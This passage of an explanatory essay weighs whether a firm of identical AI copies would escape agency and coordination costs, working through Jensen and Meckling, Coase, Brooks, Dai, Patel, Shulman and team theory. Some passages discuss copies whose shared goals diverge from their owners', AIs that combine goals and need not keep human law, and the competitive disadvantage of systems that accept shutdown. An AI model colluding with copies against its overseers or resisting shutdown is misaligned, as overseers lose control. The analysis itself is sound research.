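# Whether copies of one AI model would escape agency and coordination costs

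## What a copy shares, and what agency and coordination cost

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Whoever holds the file can run the model on as many machines as they can pay for, so a company with one capable AI worker could have thousands of identical ones. Writers on AI have asked how an organisation of such copies would compare with one made of people. Human organisations lose output partly because their members want different things and partly because sharing what they know takes time. Some writers expect an organisation of copies to escape both losses and grow far larger than any firm or state. Others doubt that it would escape one or the other of these losses.

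Suppose the best of a firm's 1,000 employees is already an AI system, and the firm replaces all 1,000 with copies of it. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a similar case, in which AI copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace the company's 30,000 middle managers. (Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.) Part of the gain has nothing to do with organisation, since the average worker is now as good as the best one used to be. It is harder to tell which of the firm's internal costs disappear. The firm may no longer need to audit expense claims, but it is less clear whether it still needs planning meetings.

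### Agency cost

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard breakdown of what divergent interests cost a firm. It starts from a relationship in which a principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes make decisions the principal would not have wanted. Agency cost is the sum of three items that result from this.

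Monitoring is what the principal spends on keeping the agent in line. Jensen and Meckling count rules and pay policies as well as watching, so a sales manager who spends Friday afternoons reading expense claims is monitoring, and so is a firm that sets budget limits or designs a bonus scheme. Bonding is what the agent spends to reassure the principal. For example, a contractor might buy insurance that will compensate the client if the contractor fails to finish the job. Residual loss is the value still lost after both sides have spent as much on monitoring and bonding as is worth spending. For example, a salesman might give away a 20% discount in the last week of the quarter because his bonus depends on the number of contracts and not on the margin. His manager may know this happens, but catching every such discount would cost more than the discounts do.

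Reducing one item can increase another, so only their sum means much. A firm with no auditors may bear its whole agency cost as residual loss, so counting the auditors that copies make redundant would not show how much the copies would save.

Jensen and Meckling also point out that the problem arises in any cooperative effort, even one without a clear boss, such as writing their paper together. In a large firm it recurs at every level. A chief executive needs the cooperation of divisional vice-presidents but cannot control them perfectly, so they divert some resources to their own ends. The vice-presidents have the same problem with their own subordinates. Jensen and Meckling analyse only the relationship between owners and senior managers, because contracts further down are more varied and less explicit. They therefore give no figure for what a firm of 1,000 loses in this way.

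If every copy wants what the firm's owner wants, all of these agency costs disappear. If the copies share a goal that differs from the owner's, only the agency costs among the copies disappear, and the owner's loss may grow. Patel sees no principal-agent problem among the copies but expects a worse one between them and the shareholders, because the AI workers would suddenly know everything about the firm while the shareholders would still know roughly nothing.

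Jensen and Meckling also warn against talking about a firm as if it were a person with intentions. They describe it as a web of contracts through which individuals with conflicting objectives reach some sort of balance, and they compare its "behaviour" to that of the wheat market. A firm of copies with one goal would be an exception, because its members would have no conflicting objectives to balance.

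### Coordination cost

Even without conflicts of interest, the cost of organising could stop a firm from growing. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm does not carry out all production, and answered by comparing two costs. Buying on the market costs more than the price alone, because the buyer has to find a seller and settle terms. Directing an employee to do the work avoids that cost but adds the cost of organising. A firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as making it on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it.

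Coase thought that organising becomes more expensive as a firm grows, partly because each additional transaction may cost more to organise than the last, and partly because the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials. Economists call these two effects together diminishing returns to management. Both can occur even when every employee is loyal. An owner with fifty shops in different towns, selling different goods at changing prices, will send some stock to the wrong place even if every shopkeeper is devoted to her. Distance, dissimilarity and changing prices are the conditions Coase himself picks out. Large firms may also have to pay more for labour and other inputs, and Coase found it hard to say whether this mattered less than the limits of management. Copies presumably don't prefer small employers, but they still need inputs such as chips and electricity.

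Coase thought the limit on a firm's size could change. He expected the telephone, the telegraph and any improvement in managerial technique to make firms larger, and cheap copies of a good manager would do the same. The claim that a firm could grow without limit is much stronger. It requires the cost of organising within the firm to stay below the cost of using the market at every size, and AI may lower the cost of using the market too.

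In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on why large software projects run late, Brooks (1975) describes how the burden of organising work grows with the number of workers. Some work, such as reaping wheat, can be split among any number of people, and some, such as bearing a child, cannot be split at all. Most software lies in between, because different people can write the parts but the parts have to fit together. For this kind of work, Brooks adds the burdens of training and communication to the work itself. Each worker has to learn the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan, so training grows in proportion to the headcount. Communication grows faster. If every part of the task needs separate coordination with every other part, *n* workers form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for 1,000. Matters that three or four people have to settle together add further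 to the burden.

If each pair talks for ten minutes a week, each member of the team of ten spends an hour and a half talking, while each member of the firm of 1,000 spends 166.5 of the week's 168 hours.

Firms route communication through a central office instead of linking everyone to everyone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, note that a headquarters linked to each of *n* local managers needs *n* links, while full decentralisation needs *n*(*n* − 1), twice Brooks's figure because it counts both directions. For 1,000 managers, that is 1,000 links instead of 999,000. But everything then passes through headquarters, and the people there can take in only so much, which brings back Coase's limit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to loosen this limit by writing down local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and by processing far more of it at headquarters.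 They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their model doesn't require the AI systems to be copies of one another.

Of the costs Brooks describes, copying most obviously affects training. In his example, three programmers have four months for a job, and the first month's work takes them two months. Their manager adds two people, and one of the experienced programmers spends a month training them. The training uses three person-months that were not in the estimate, and the product is as late as it would have been if nobody had joined. Would adding two copies of the experienced programmer instead have saved the schedule?

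### Copies, instances and contexts

That depends on what copying carries over. Strictly, a copy is a running system with the same weights as another. One run of a model is an instance, and each instance has its own context, which is the text and other data it can attend to at one time, up to a maximum length. The weights hold what the model learned in training, such as a programming language. Project details, such as the plan, the customer's request from last Tuesday and the bug that another instance found an hour ago, are available to an instance only if they are in its context or in stored notes it can load. So the two new copies would start with knowledge of the technology but would still have to read about the project.

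Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for its programming tool Claude Code, shows how far copies can differ in practice. An instance working on a task can start other instances, called subagents. By default a subagent runs on the same model as its parent, and so is a copy of it, though a user can choose a cheaper model instead. Each subagent has its own context, instructions, tools and permissions. Two of the built-in kinds skip the project's instruction files, which the others load. A subagent does its search or test and returns a summary, so the parent never sees most of what the subagent read. This is meant to keep search results from flooding the parent's context.

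The same page lets users deny a subagent certain tools or cap the number of turns it may take. Jensen and Meckling count operating rules and budget limits as monitoring when they restrain an agent whose aims differ from the principal's. Such rules and limits also guard against mistakes, which even a perfectly loyal worker makes, so their presence alone does not show whether agency costs persist among copies.

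An operator can also duplicate the context along with the weights. The two instances then start out identical and begin to differ when only one of them receives a message. A reader's comment under Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020), an essay on groups of AI systems that work together, describes a nine-step scale of sameness, from bit-for-bit identity, through shared weights with some shared memory and shared weights with none, down to systems of different design. The 1,000 copies in the firm would probably sit in the upper half of that scale, and would move down it as they worked.

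Knowledge that one instance has and another lacks must be transferred, and this can happen in four ways. An instance can send text or write to a file that others read. It could also send a latent message, made of the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes to produce its next word) instead of words. Or a developer or an automatic process could change the weights, so that every copy run from then on already has the knowledge.

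In 2026, agents commonly use text and shared files to coordinate. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes several Claude agents that share the daily upkeep of a codebase, with people and agents in the same message threads. Claude Code can also run a team of instances that write to each other directly, a feature that Anthropic labels experimental and leaves off by default. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each team member has a mailbox stored as a file on disk, and the members normally work from a shared task list. The software locks a file when an instance claims a task, because two instances may try to claim the same one at once. Identical weights don't prevent these collisions, and if anything, copies that rank the open tasks in the same way will collide more often.

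Anthropic warns that teams add coordination overhead and use many more tokens, the units of text that models read and write, than a single session. It recommends a single session or subagents instead for sequential tasks, edits to the same file, and work with many dependencies. Brooks made much the same distinction for human programmers.

Latent messages and changes to the weights are central to the firm that Patel imagines, though he presents both as future possibilities. He expects "approximately no miscommunication" once models can exchange their internal representations.

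### Three positions

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that a company whose workers were all AI systems aligned with its chief executive would avoid almost all the internal costs of differences in values, and could grow much larger than today's companies. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) Dai calls these internal costs "coordination costs", but the ones listed, such as principal-agent problems, auditing and costly signalling, are mostly agency costs in Jensen and Meckling's sense. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

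Other writers accept that copies would share a goal but reply that moving information would still take resources, a situation economists study in team theory. Others deny that identical weights guarantee a shared goal. Ngo allows that the members of a collective may start out identical and yet have different goals. A goal that refers to its holder, such as "my task succeeds", can bring two perfect copies into conflict.

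Experiments could test part of this disagreement, especially whether instances with the same weights keep to one goal when their instructions and histories differ. Another part is how much human firms lose to conflicting motives and how much to the difficulty of sharing information. If nearly all the loss comes from motives, firms made of copies could outgrow every existing company, though they would still need meetings to share information. If information accounts for much of the loss, the case for enormous firms depends on how steeply the cost of sharing it rises with the number of copies, and on whether latent messages or merged weights would lower that cost. Copying may also add a cost that is smaller for a mixed human workforce. Copies tend to be wrong on the same cases, so a firm may learn little by having one copy check another's work.

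## The case that copies would escape both costs

Dai makes the argument for very large firms in one paragraph of *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. The argument has four premises when written out in steps.

1. In many industries, one large company can produce more cheaply, or waste less, than several small ones.
2. Among people, the cost of coordination grows faster than the number of people. At some size it cancels the advantage of being large, and companies stop growing.
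3. Almost all of that cost comes from differences in values.
4. Copies of one AGI, all aligned with the same person, do not differ in their values, or differ much less than people do.

If all four are true, a company run by such copies could grow well past the size at which human companies stop growing. Dai thinks some governments would notice this. They might nationalise everything productive in the country, put it under one AGI that answers to a leader or a small group, and out-compete countries that refuse to do the same. The AGI would only have to be what Dai calls intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its overseer wants, and wouldn't have to be benevolent.

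Large companies often have lower costs. A company that spends $1 billion designing a chip needs to recover less from each chip if it sells more of them, and a messaging service is more useful when more people use it. Dai also mentions a less familiar gain, from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose a steel monopoly makes steel for $600 a tonne and sells it for $1,000, and a railway monopoly would build a new line if steel cost $800 or less. The railway doesn't build the line, although steel is worth more to the railway than it costs to make. If one company owned both, the steel division could charge the railway division $600 a tonne, and the railway division would build the line.

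Dai gives no figures for how fast coordination costs grow, and instead refers to discussions of *Moral Mazes*, a book about life among corporate managers. Brooks's count of pairs also grows faster than headcount, but he was counting the conversations needed by programmers who all want the software to work. Fast growth alone therefore does not show that differing values are the cause. Dai supports that claim, premise 3, with a list of the costs that differing values cause.

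### Why shared values would remove each cost

Asymmetric information is the broadest item on the list. In economics, the term implies both that one person knows something another does not and that the other can't find out just by asking. As Dai explains in the comments under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, people with different values often can't expect honest answers from each other. Dai's example is a monopolist who would like to charge each buyer a penny less than the product is worth to them. Suppose it is worth $60 to one customer and $30 to another, and costs $10 to supply. Neither customer will admit to the true figure, so the seller has to pick one price for both. A price just under $60 earns about $50 from one sale, and a price just under $30 earns about $40 from two. The seller picks the higher price, and the second customer goes without something worth $20 more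 to them than it costs to supply. If all three wanted the same thing, the seller could ask each customer what the product was worth to them and expect an honest answer.

The same thing happens inside firms. A department head who knows that a project needs eighteen months may tell head office that it needs twelve, because head office would reject the true figure. Dai also lists the "market for lemons", in which the owner of a good used car can't prove that it is good, so buyers offer only an average price and owners of good cars stop selling. A manager who offers an excellent employee to another department has the same problem. If the two managers were copies with the same values, one could ask whether the employee is good and believe the other's answer.

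Dai treats principal-agent problems as a special case of asymmetric information, so honest reporting by employees would reduce the need for monitoring. The employer would only have to check for mistakes.

People use costly signals when their word is not enough. An employee stays late to look committed, or a consultant gets an expensive degree mainly to prove that she can. A copy that knows another copy shares its values can take its word without such signals.

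The last item is a suboptimal Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing course alone, although everybody would gain if all changed together. If head office cuts every budget request by 10%, each department pads its request by 10%, and a department that stopped padding would lose money. Department heads who cared about the firm's profit rather than their own budgets would have no reason to pad.

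Dai's claim is a little too strong, because shared values do not remove every poor equilibrium. Suppose two copies have to choose a file format. The company gains 10 if both use the new one, 6 if both use the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. If each expects the other to use the old format, each does best by using it too, so the company gains only 6 even though the copies agree on which outcome is best. One message would solve the problem, since each would believe the other. The remaining coordination cost is that of sending and reading messages, which is trivial for two copies and harder to guess for a million.

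Free riding is another cost to add to Dai's list. In a large group, each member's contribution makes almost no difference to a shared benefit, so self-interested members leave the work to others, even when all of them want the benefit. Sotala takes this point from the economist Mancur Olson in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), and argues that copies of a mind without self-interest could co-operate perfectly, with no costs from defection or enforcement. He claims that someone might construct such minds, not that copying alone is enough, and he allows that digital copies of human minds might co-operate no better than people do now.

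### From combined goals to copies

Dai had been working towards this argument for more than ten years, and the early version didn't involve copies. The mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares two ways for companies to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because neither knows what the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of this but take on agency costs.

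Two AI systems would face the same choice, but Dai thought they could merge without the permanent agency costs. Each has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the system wants it. The two systems build a third one that maximises a weighted average of their functions,

*U* = *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

where *w* is the weight they agree to give the first system's goals. They then hand over all their information and property to the new system. Each has to verify only once, during construction, that the new system really will pursue *U*. Dai suggested that any society of AI systems might voluntarily combine into a single one in this way. (This combines goals, and is a different operation from combining the weights of separately trained copies.)

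Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, concluding that AI systems that can combine their goals don't need laws to prevent conflict among themselves, so people can't count on them to preserve human law out of their own need for it. Dai also concluded that a system that lets a human shut it down or change it may be unable to combine with one that doesn't, which would put the safer system at a competitive disadvantage.

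The proposal assumes that an AI system has an explicit utility function that can be found and averaged, but systems trained as neural networks may not have one. Dai's later argument is stronger because copying avoids this problem. Copies of one AGI that all defer to the same person start with the original's goals, so they don't need a formula for those goals or a bargain over *w*.

### How much of the cost comes from values?

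Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned premise 3 in the comments under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. He accepted that aligned AGI workers would have no principal-agent problems, but pointed out that different copies would still know different things. Dai replied that passing information between copies seemed a much smaller cost. Shah wasn't sure. In his experience at large companies, his aims had not conflicted with the company's, but the company's plan, so far as it had one, was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to everyone might take so much effort that even perfectly loyal workers would do better without knowing it.

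Dai answered with what amounts to another premise:

5. A company whose members share values can stop the remaining costs from limiting its size, by running its divisions as if they were separate companies.

The idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Each division makes its own plans, and the chief executive looks only for the rare cases in which coordinating two divisions would be worthwhile, such as the price of steel in the railway example. A merged company can then do at least as well as its parts did on their own. Information may still be hard to move, but the merged company doesn't have to move more of it than the separate companies did.

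Shah worried that divisions that survive or fail together are no longer tested against rivals, although he guessed the loss would be small. Dai replied that each division could keep its own profit-and-loss account, and the company could close a division that lost more than it was worth to the others. Shah had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its field, so the company would have nothing to compare that division with, but he wasn't certain this would happen.

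By the end, Shah was more convinced that principal-agent problems are significantly larger than the other costs. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had written that people with perfectly matched values could coordinate quite badly. Dai had looked for a list of the other factors in Hanson's writing but found none, and Hanson had not answered when Dai asked him.

Neither of them had measured anything. Shah was persuaded partly by a list of corporate inefficiencies that seem to come from differing values, but a long list doesn't show that these problems do more harm than the difficulty of explaining a complicated plan. The divisions argument is better, but if the divisions really do work like separate companies, the owner gains only from the rare interventions. A firm could then own a whole economy and run it much as before, apart from occasional changes such as cheaper steel for the railways.

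Shah and Dai also disagreed about whether competition would push countries towards one central AGI. Shah doubted it, because a country with a less efficient economy doesn't disappear, except perhaps through war. Dai thought that such countries would lose bargaining power until their views hardly mattered. But Dai admitted that predicting the future from theory is risky, since many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets.

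### One mind running the firm

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, developed *What fully automated firms will look like* with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI. Where Dai tries to show that a firm of copies could live with the cost of information, Patel expects most of that cost to go:

6. Copies can pass on what they know quickly and almost without loss, and a central model can take it all in.

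Sundar Pichai can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, hundreds of products and millions of customers, so he works from filtered reports and dashboards. Patel imagines AI copies of him writing the strategy for every product, reviewing every code change and answering every customer. Only the number of chips available would limit how much they could oversee. This would remove conflicts of interest, as well as the problem of middle managers who mean well but lack the judgement to see what matters.

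Patel puts a central model, which he calls mega-Sundar, above these copies. It sends out specialised versions of itself and later absorbs what they have learned. They might report in written summaries or latent messages, or someone might edit the central model's weights directly to add a particular insight. It would take experiments to find out how well latent messages and merged weights work.

Sotala gives a more modest reason to expect copies to communicate well. People misunderstand each other partly because they attach slightly different concepts to the same word. Copies have very similar concepts, so they should misunderstand each other less. But the receiving copy still has to read a message and work out what to do about it.

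Judging by Patel's own numbers, this work would be expensive. He thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar to get millions of hours of strategic planning and simulations of how regulators and rivals would respond. The money may be well spent, but much of it would go to fitting the firm's work together, which is a coordination cost. Computing would take over the work of Coase's overloaded manager, and nobody knows how fast its cost would grow with the firm.

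Patel describes the specialised versions as distilled, which normally means that a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A distilled model has different weights from the original, so it is not strictly a copy. Any reason to think that exact copies share a goal therefore applies less directly to a data-centre operator and a negotiator distilled separately from the same AI chief executive.

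### Copying the whole firm

Patel also expects firms to copy entire teams. A small group that has worked well together, such as the early staff of SpaceX, could take on a thousand projects at once, with all its working habits intact. He takes the larger version of the idea from the writer Gwern Branwen:

7. Human firms can't reproduce themselves, and AI firms can.

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen argues that the best-run company of fifty years ago has not filled the world with its descendants because companies don't copy themselves. Evolution requires variation, selection and replication. Companies vary a great deal in efficiency, and bad ones go bankrupt, but when a large company spins off a division, the result may be nothing like the parent and may lack whatever made the parent successful. Branwen's impression is that, new technology aside, the average company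 is hardly more efficient than it was fifty years ago. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* similarly argues that much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, and a chief executive cannot split in two as a bacterium can.

A company made of software could be copied. Patel suggests that if Elon Musk is unusually good at building hardware companies, the owner of an equivalent AI could run 100 copies of it, each with $100 million and a different industry. The owner could then copy the most successful firms. Copying would also make it easier to keep a firm's culture as it grows, since new staff would already share it.

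Branwen and Patel both think such a firm would still need an outside test. Branwen asks readers to imagine running a business in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions over many years and gets one bit of information at the end, which doesn't show whether the fault lay with the accountant, the research budget or the choice of city. Learning this way is very slow and wasteful, but a company can't explain away bankruptcy. Internal planning is much faster, but it can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. Branwen thinks the slow test is needed to correct errors in the fast planning.

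Patel accepts this, and so does not think that one firm must end up with the whole economy. A company that grows too large may drift away from what customers want, and profit and loss would reveal this. Shah has a similar worry about divisions without rivals. The worry applies more strongly to copies, which may all believe in the same bad plan. This drift would limit a firm's size even if its workers were loyal and communicated quickly.

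The other reservation is that Patel expects a worse agency problem between the copies and the shareholders. Dai's argument avoids this problem by assuming, in premise 4, that the copies are aligned with one person. The copies in Patel's firm agree perfectly with each other, but they aren't guaranteed to be aligned with the firm's owners. Patel's essay is better evidence of what copying might make possible than of what firms will do, because it leaves this problem unresolved and he has only 25% confidence in the overall picture.

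### Superorganisms

Nine years before Dai's post, Carl Shulman made a related argument about emulations, programs that reproduce a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism. In an Oxford seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he made the argument about intelligent software in general and compared the groups to social insects.

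The sacrifice is useful because a firm can profit from deleting copies. Suppose an emulated lawyer does her best work at ten in the morning after a good night's sleep. Her firm can save her state at ten, start a fresh copy from it for every short task, and delete each copy when the task is done, so no copy gets tired or bored. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour or so. The firm could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest.

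Most people would not want to stop existing at eleven, so Shulman needs a reason why the lawyer would agree. Some people think survival depends on psychological continuity, so for them deletion with a saved copy from the night before may be no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of it. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman notes that the question was about a single successor, not two copies alive at once. Others might accept deletion for the sake of their values, as a soldier may accept death for her country. And an employer doesn't need most people to agree, because it can emulate someone who does and copy that person as often as it likes.

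Even a selfish original would have reason to make her copies care about one another. If the original, A, creates copies B and C and cares equally about both, she gets more of what she wants when B and C also care equally about each other.

For the question of agency costs, the most important use of saved states is to keep values fixed:

8. A firm can keep its copies loyal by testing one saved state thoroughly, starting every copy from it, and replacing each copy before its values have time to change.

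Shulman acknowledges that copies with different experiences may come to want different things, and his solution is to delete them regularly. He imagines an army, a police force and a civil service staffed by such copies, perhaps with a separate copy watching each of the other residents. Two states that distrust each other could exchange inspectors, because regularly resetting an inspector to its saved state would erase the secrets it had learned. He also considers a first strike that would destroy the enemy but lead to retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested individuals would see this as a disaster, but for a superorganism that could rebuild its numbers on captured hardware, it would be little different from an ordinary day's deletions.

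Language models are in some ways better suited to this than emulations. Every instance starts from the same weights, and an operator can discard its context at the end of a task without first having to find a model with the right view of personal identity. Whether agents will put their own tasks at risk for a group is a separate question, and the OpenAI incident of July 2026 provides some evidence on it.

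In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that resetting everyone to one saved state would greatly reduce innovation, because copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily be merged into a single mind. The best all-round emulation may be much worse at each job than the best emulation for that job. Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts would deliver most of the gains Shulman describes, at lower cost than maintaining shared values. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation to end when it can no longer pay for its computing. He expects copies to make organisations somewhat larger, but sees no reason for them to grow to the size of a civilisation.

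Dai accepts that a firm that gives each job to the emulation that does it best will end up with emulations of different people, who have different values. But Dai thinks that each copy of an AGI could specialise and probably stay aligned with the others, so AGI organisations could grow larger than organisations of emulations.

Two parts of the case conflict. Shulman keeps copies loyal by deleting their experience, while Patel's firm improves by keeping it. A copy can write its findings in a file before the firm deletes the copy, but much of what a skilled worker learns on the job can't be captured in a file. The longer a firm lets its copies learn, the weaker the original loyalty test becomes as evidence that they are still loyal.

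### Bostrom's collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the same possibility in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Collective superintelligence* reports that he defines a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The individual members need not be brilliant. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, such a system is especially good at work that can be divided into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better can improve it. Bostrom also expects digital minds to be able to share memories, and to have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates.

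Bostrom's claim about organisation is weaker than Dai's. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he says an AI system could avoid "a sizeable chunk" of the inefficiencies that agency problems cause in human enterprises, because its parts need not have preferences of their own. He adds that such a system could keep its secrets better because it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe, an advantage that Dai does not list.

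The notes in *Superintelligence 5* are more sceptical that having many minds is an advantage. A group generally has more communication overhead than a single mind, so one very fast mind should be able to do at least as well as a group with the same total capacity. Their best counterexample is that groups of people combine different knowledge and approaches. Exact copies start without that variety and would have to get it from different instructions and experience.

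### Which premises concern motives, and which information

Three of the eight premises are about motives: that most coordination costs come from differing values (3), that copies share their values (4), and that saved states can keep those values shared (8). The premises that a firm can leave its divisions to plan separately (5) and that copies communicate almost without loss (6) are about information. The premise that AI firms can reproduce themselves (7) is also mostly about information, since a human spin-off can lack the parent's know-how even when everyone in it is loyal. Problems of motive or of information could make coordination costs grow faster than headcount (2), and economies of scale (1) have nothing to do with either.

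The information premises depend on the motive premises more than the motive premises depend on them. If copies shared a goal but communicated no better than people do, Dai's large firm could still exist as loosely managed divisions, though it would look little like Patel's single mind. If their goals differed, each copy would use even a perfect channel to tell the others whatever it wanted them to believe, and the firm would need auditors again.

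## The case that a shared goal leaves the cost of information

Suppose Dai is right and every copy in the firm wants what its owner wants. The copies will still read different emails and deal with different customers, so each will know things the others don't. Economists call such a group a team, which Radner (2018) defines as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different things and may act on different information. Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak developed the theory from the 1950s on. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (Marschak 1955) presents the team as a particularly simple kind of organisation to study before harder ones. People rarely agree as completely as the theory assumes, but the copies in Dai's firm would come close.

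### One payoff, different information

*Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) summarizes the theory. The world is in some state *x*, which no member of the team sees in full. Member *i* sees a signal *y*ᵢ that depends on the state, and follows a rule for choosing an action *a*ᵢ based on that signal. The state and the actions together determine a single payoff, ω(*x*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), and every member wants to maximize its average. The team problem is to find the best set of rules, given who sees what. If a firm solves this problem for two arrangements of who sees what, the difference between the average payoffs is the most it should pay to move from the worse arrangement to the better one.

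Two copies are enough to show how this works. Each runs one shop of a chain and sets a price there. Copy 1 sees *x*₁, the price that would suit its own town, and copy 2 sees *x*₂. Both figures are differences from the chain's usual price, with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of each other. The owner wants each price to suit its town, but also wants the two prices close together because customers compare them. Both copies therefore try to minimise the same loss:

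(*a*₁ − *x*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *x*₂)² + (*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

If the copies exchange no messages, copy 1 knows only that copy 2's price will be 0 on average. Matching each price exactly to its town would leave a large gap between the two prices, but ignoring the towns would produce prices that don't suit them. If both copies use a rule of the form *a* = *cx*, the expected loss is 2(1 − *c*)² + 2*c*². This is smallest at *c* = 1/2, so each copy should set its price halfway between 0 and the price that suits its town. The expected loss is then 1, with half coming from the gap between the prices and a quarter from the mismatch in each town.

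If each copy tells the other what it has seen, the best prices are *a*₁ = (2*x*₁ + *x*₂)/3 and *a*₂ = (*x*₁ + 2*x*₂)/3. Each of the three differences in the formula is then, in absolute value, one third of the gap between *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the expected loss falls to 2/3. Full exchange is worth 1/3, and a message in only one direction is worth 1/6. If writing and reading the messages costs more than 1/3, the copies should not send them, and the owner has to accept prices that suit neither town very well. Auditing the copies would not reduce this loss, because neither has lied or shirked.

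The copies can act alone most of the time and meet only when one of them sees something unusual. Marschak and Radner studied this arrangement, called management by exception. Suppose a meeting between the two shops costs 1/2. A daily meeting would lose money, because it would save only 1/3 on average. But if copy 1 sees a signal of 3, three standard deviations from normal, a meeting would save at least 1.5 on average, so copy 1 should call one. Brooks's figure of 499,500 pairs is therefore an upper bound for loyal workers, because most of them have nothing unusual to tell each other in a given week.

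Garicano and Prat point out that when a team shares a goal, better information for one member can never lower the team's expected payoff, because that member could keep using the old decision rule. When people's interests conflict, better information for one of them can lower their joint payoff, as in the market for used cars. Even in a team, the result holds only if reading the information uses no resources, and an instance has limited room in its context.

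In the best plan for a team, each member's rule is the best reply to the others' rules. Marschak and Radner called this person-by-person optimality. Copies might reach it with little discussion, because copy 1 can work out what it would do in copy 2's place and so predict that copy 2 will move its price halfway. But a set of best replies is certain to be the best plan only if the payoff is smooth and concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak. The shop example meets this condition, but the choice between two file formats doesn't, and two copies that both expect the old format will stay with it even if the new one is better.

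### When many tasks have to fit together

Garicano and Prat also describe a model by Dessein and Santos (2006) that extends the shop problem to many tasks. Each task has its own local news, and the worker in charge can adapt to it. But the other tasks then have to fit the change, and a message about it gets through only with probability *p*. The worker should act on this fraction of the local news:

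*A* / (*A* + *C*(*n* − *t*)(1 − *p*)).

Here *A* is the importance of adapting, *C* is the importance of fitting together, *n* is the number of tasks and *t* is the number each worker handles. If there are two tasks, each with its own worker, and adapting and fitting together are equally important, then without messages the fraction is 1/2, as it was for the shops.

In a firm with 1,000 tasks and one copy on each, each copy should act on about 1% of what it learns locally if 90% of messages get through. That share rises to 9% if 99% get through, and returns to about half only at 99.9%. A large team with ordinary communication does best by sticking rigidly to its plan, even though every member is loyal and can see that the plan doesn't fit. Patel's "approximately no miscommunication" is therefore more important than it may look, because even when 99% of messages get through, the copies should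 disregard most of what they learn locally.

The model makes the strict assumption that every task must fit every other. If each task has to fit only ten others, a copy can act on half its local news when 90% of messages get through. A firm can also reduce the messages needed between workers by giving each worker more tasks. Among people this sacrifices specialisation, since someone who is both salesman and engineer may be mediocre at both jobs. A copy already has both skills in its weights, so it should lose less by taking on both jobs, until the work no longer fits in its context. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues generally favour systems of many limited agents in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, but they accept that one agent may do better when a task depends on keeping a single context.

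A firm can also reduce the cost of information by choosing its divisions well. Jacques Crémer asked in 1980 how a firm should group its units if units in the same division can respond to one another's new information but divisions must agree on transfers in advance. He found that the best grouping makes transfers between divisions as predictable as possible. Dai's reply to Shah, that a huge company can leave its divisions to plan alone, works well where those transfers are predictable. A railway that needs the same tonnage of steel every month can belong to a different division from the steelworks. If a chip design and its software both change every week, putting them in separate divisions will be expensive however the firm divides the work.

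Copies also tend to interpret the same evidence alike. Prat showed in 2002 that this similarity helps a team whose members must match their actions but hurts one whose members are searching for something, because searchers do better if their mistakes differ. Garicano and Prat compare armies, which often send all their officers through the same schools, with innovative businesses, which value a mixed workforce.

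### How long it takes to combine reports

Team theory can show what a piece of information is worth, but it does not model the cost of collecting it. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models managers as information processors of limited capacity, and judges a firm's structure by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision.

Suppose head office has to find the best of 1,024 project proposals. A single manager who looks at one proposal per step needs 1,024 steps. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, state Radner's shortest possible time for *N* items and *P* managers as

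*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*.

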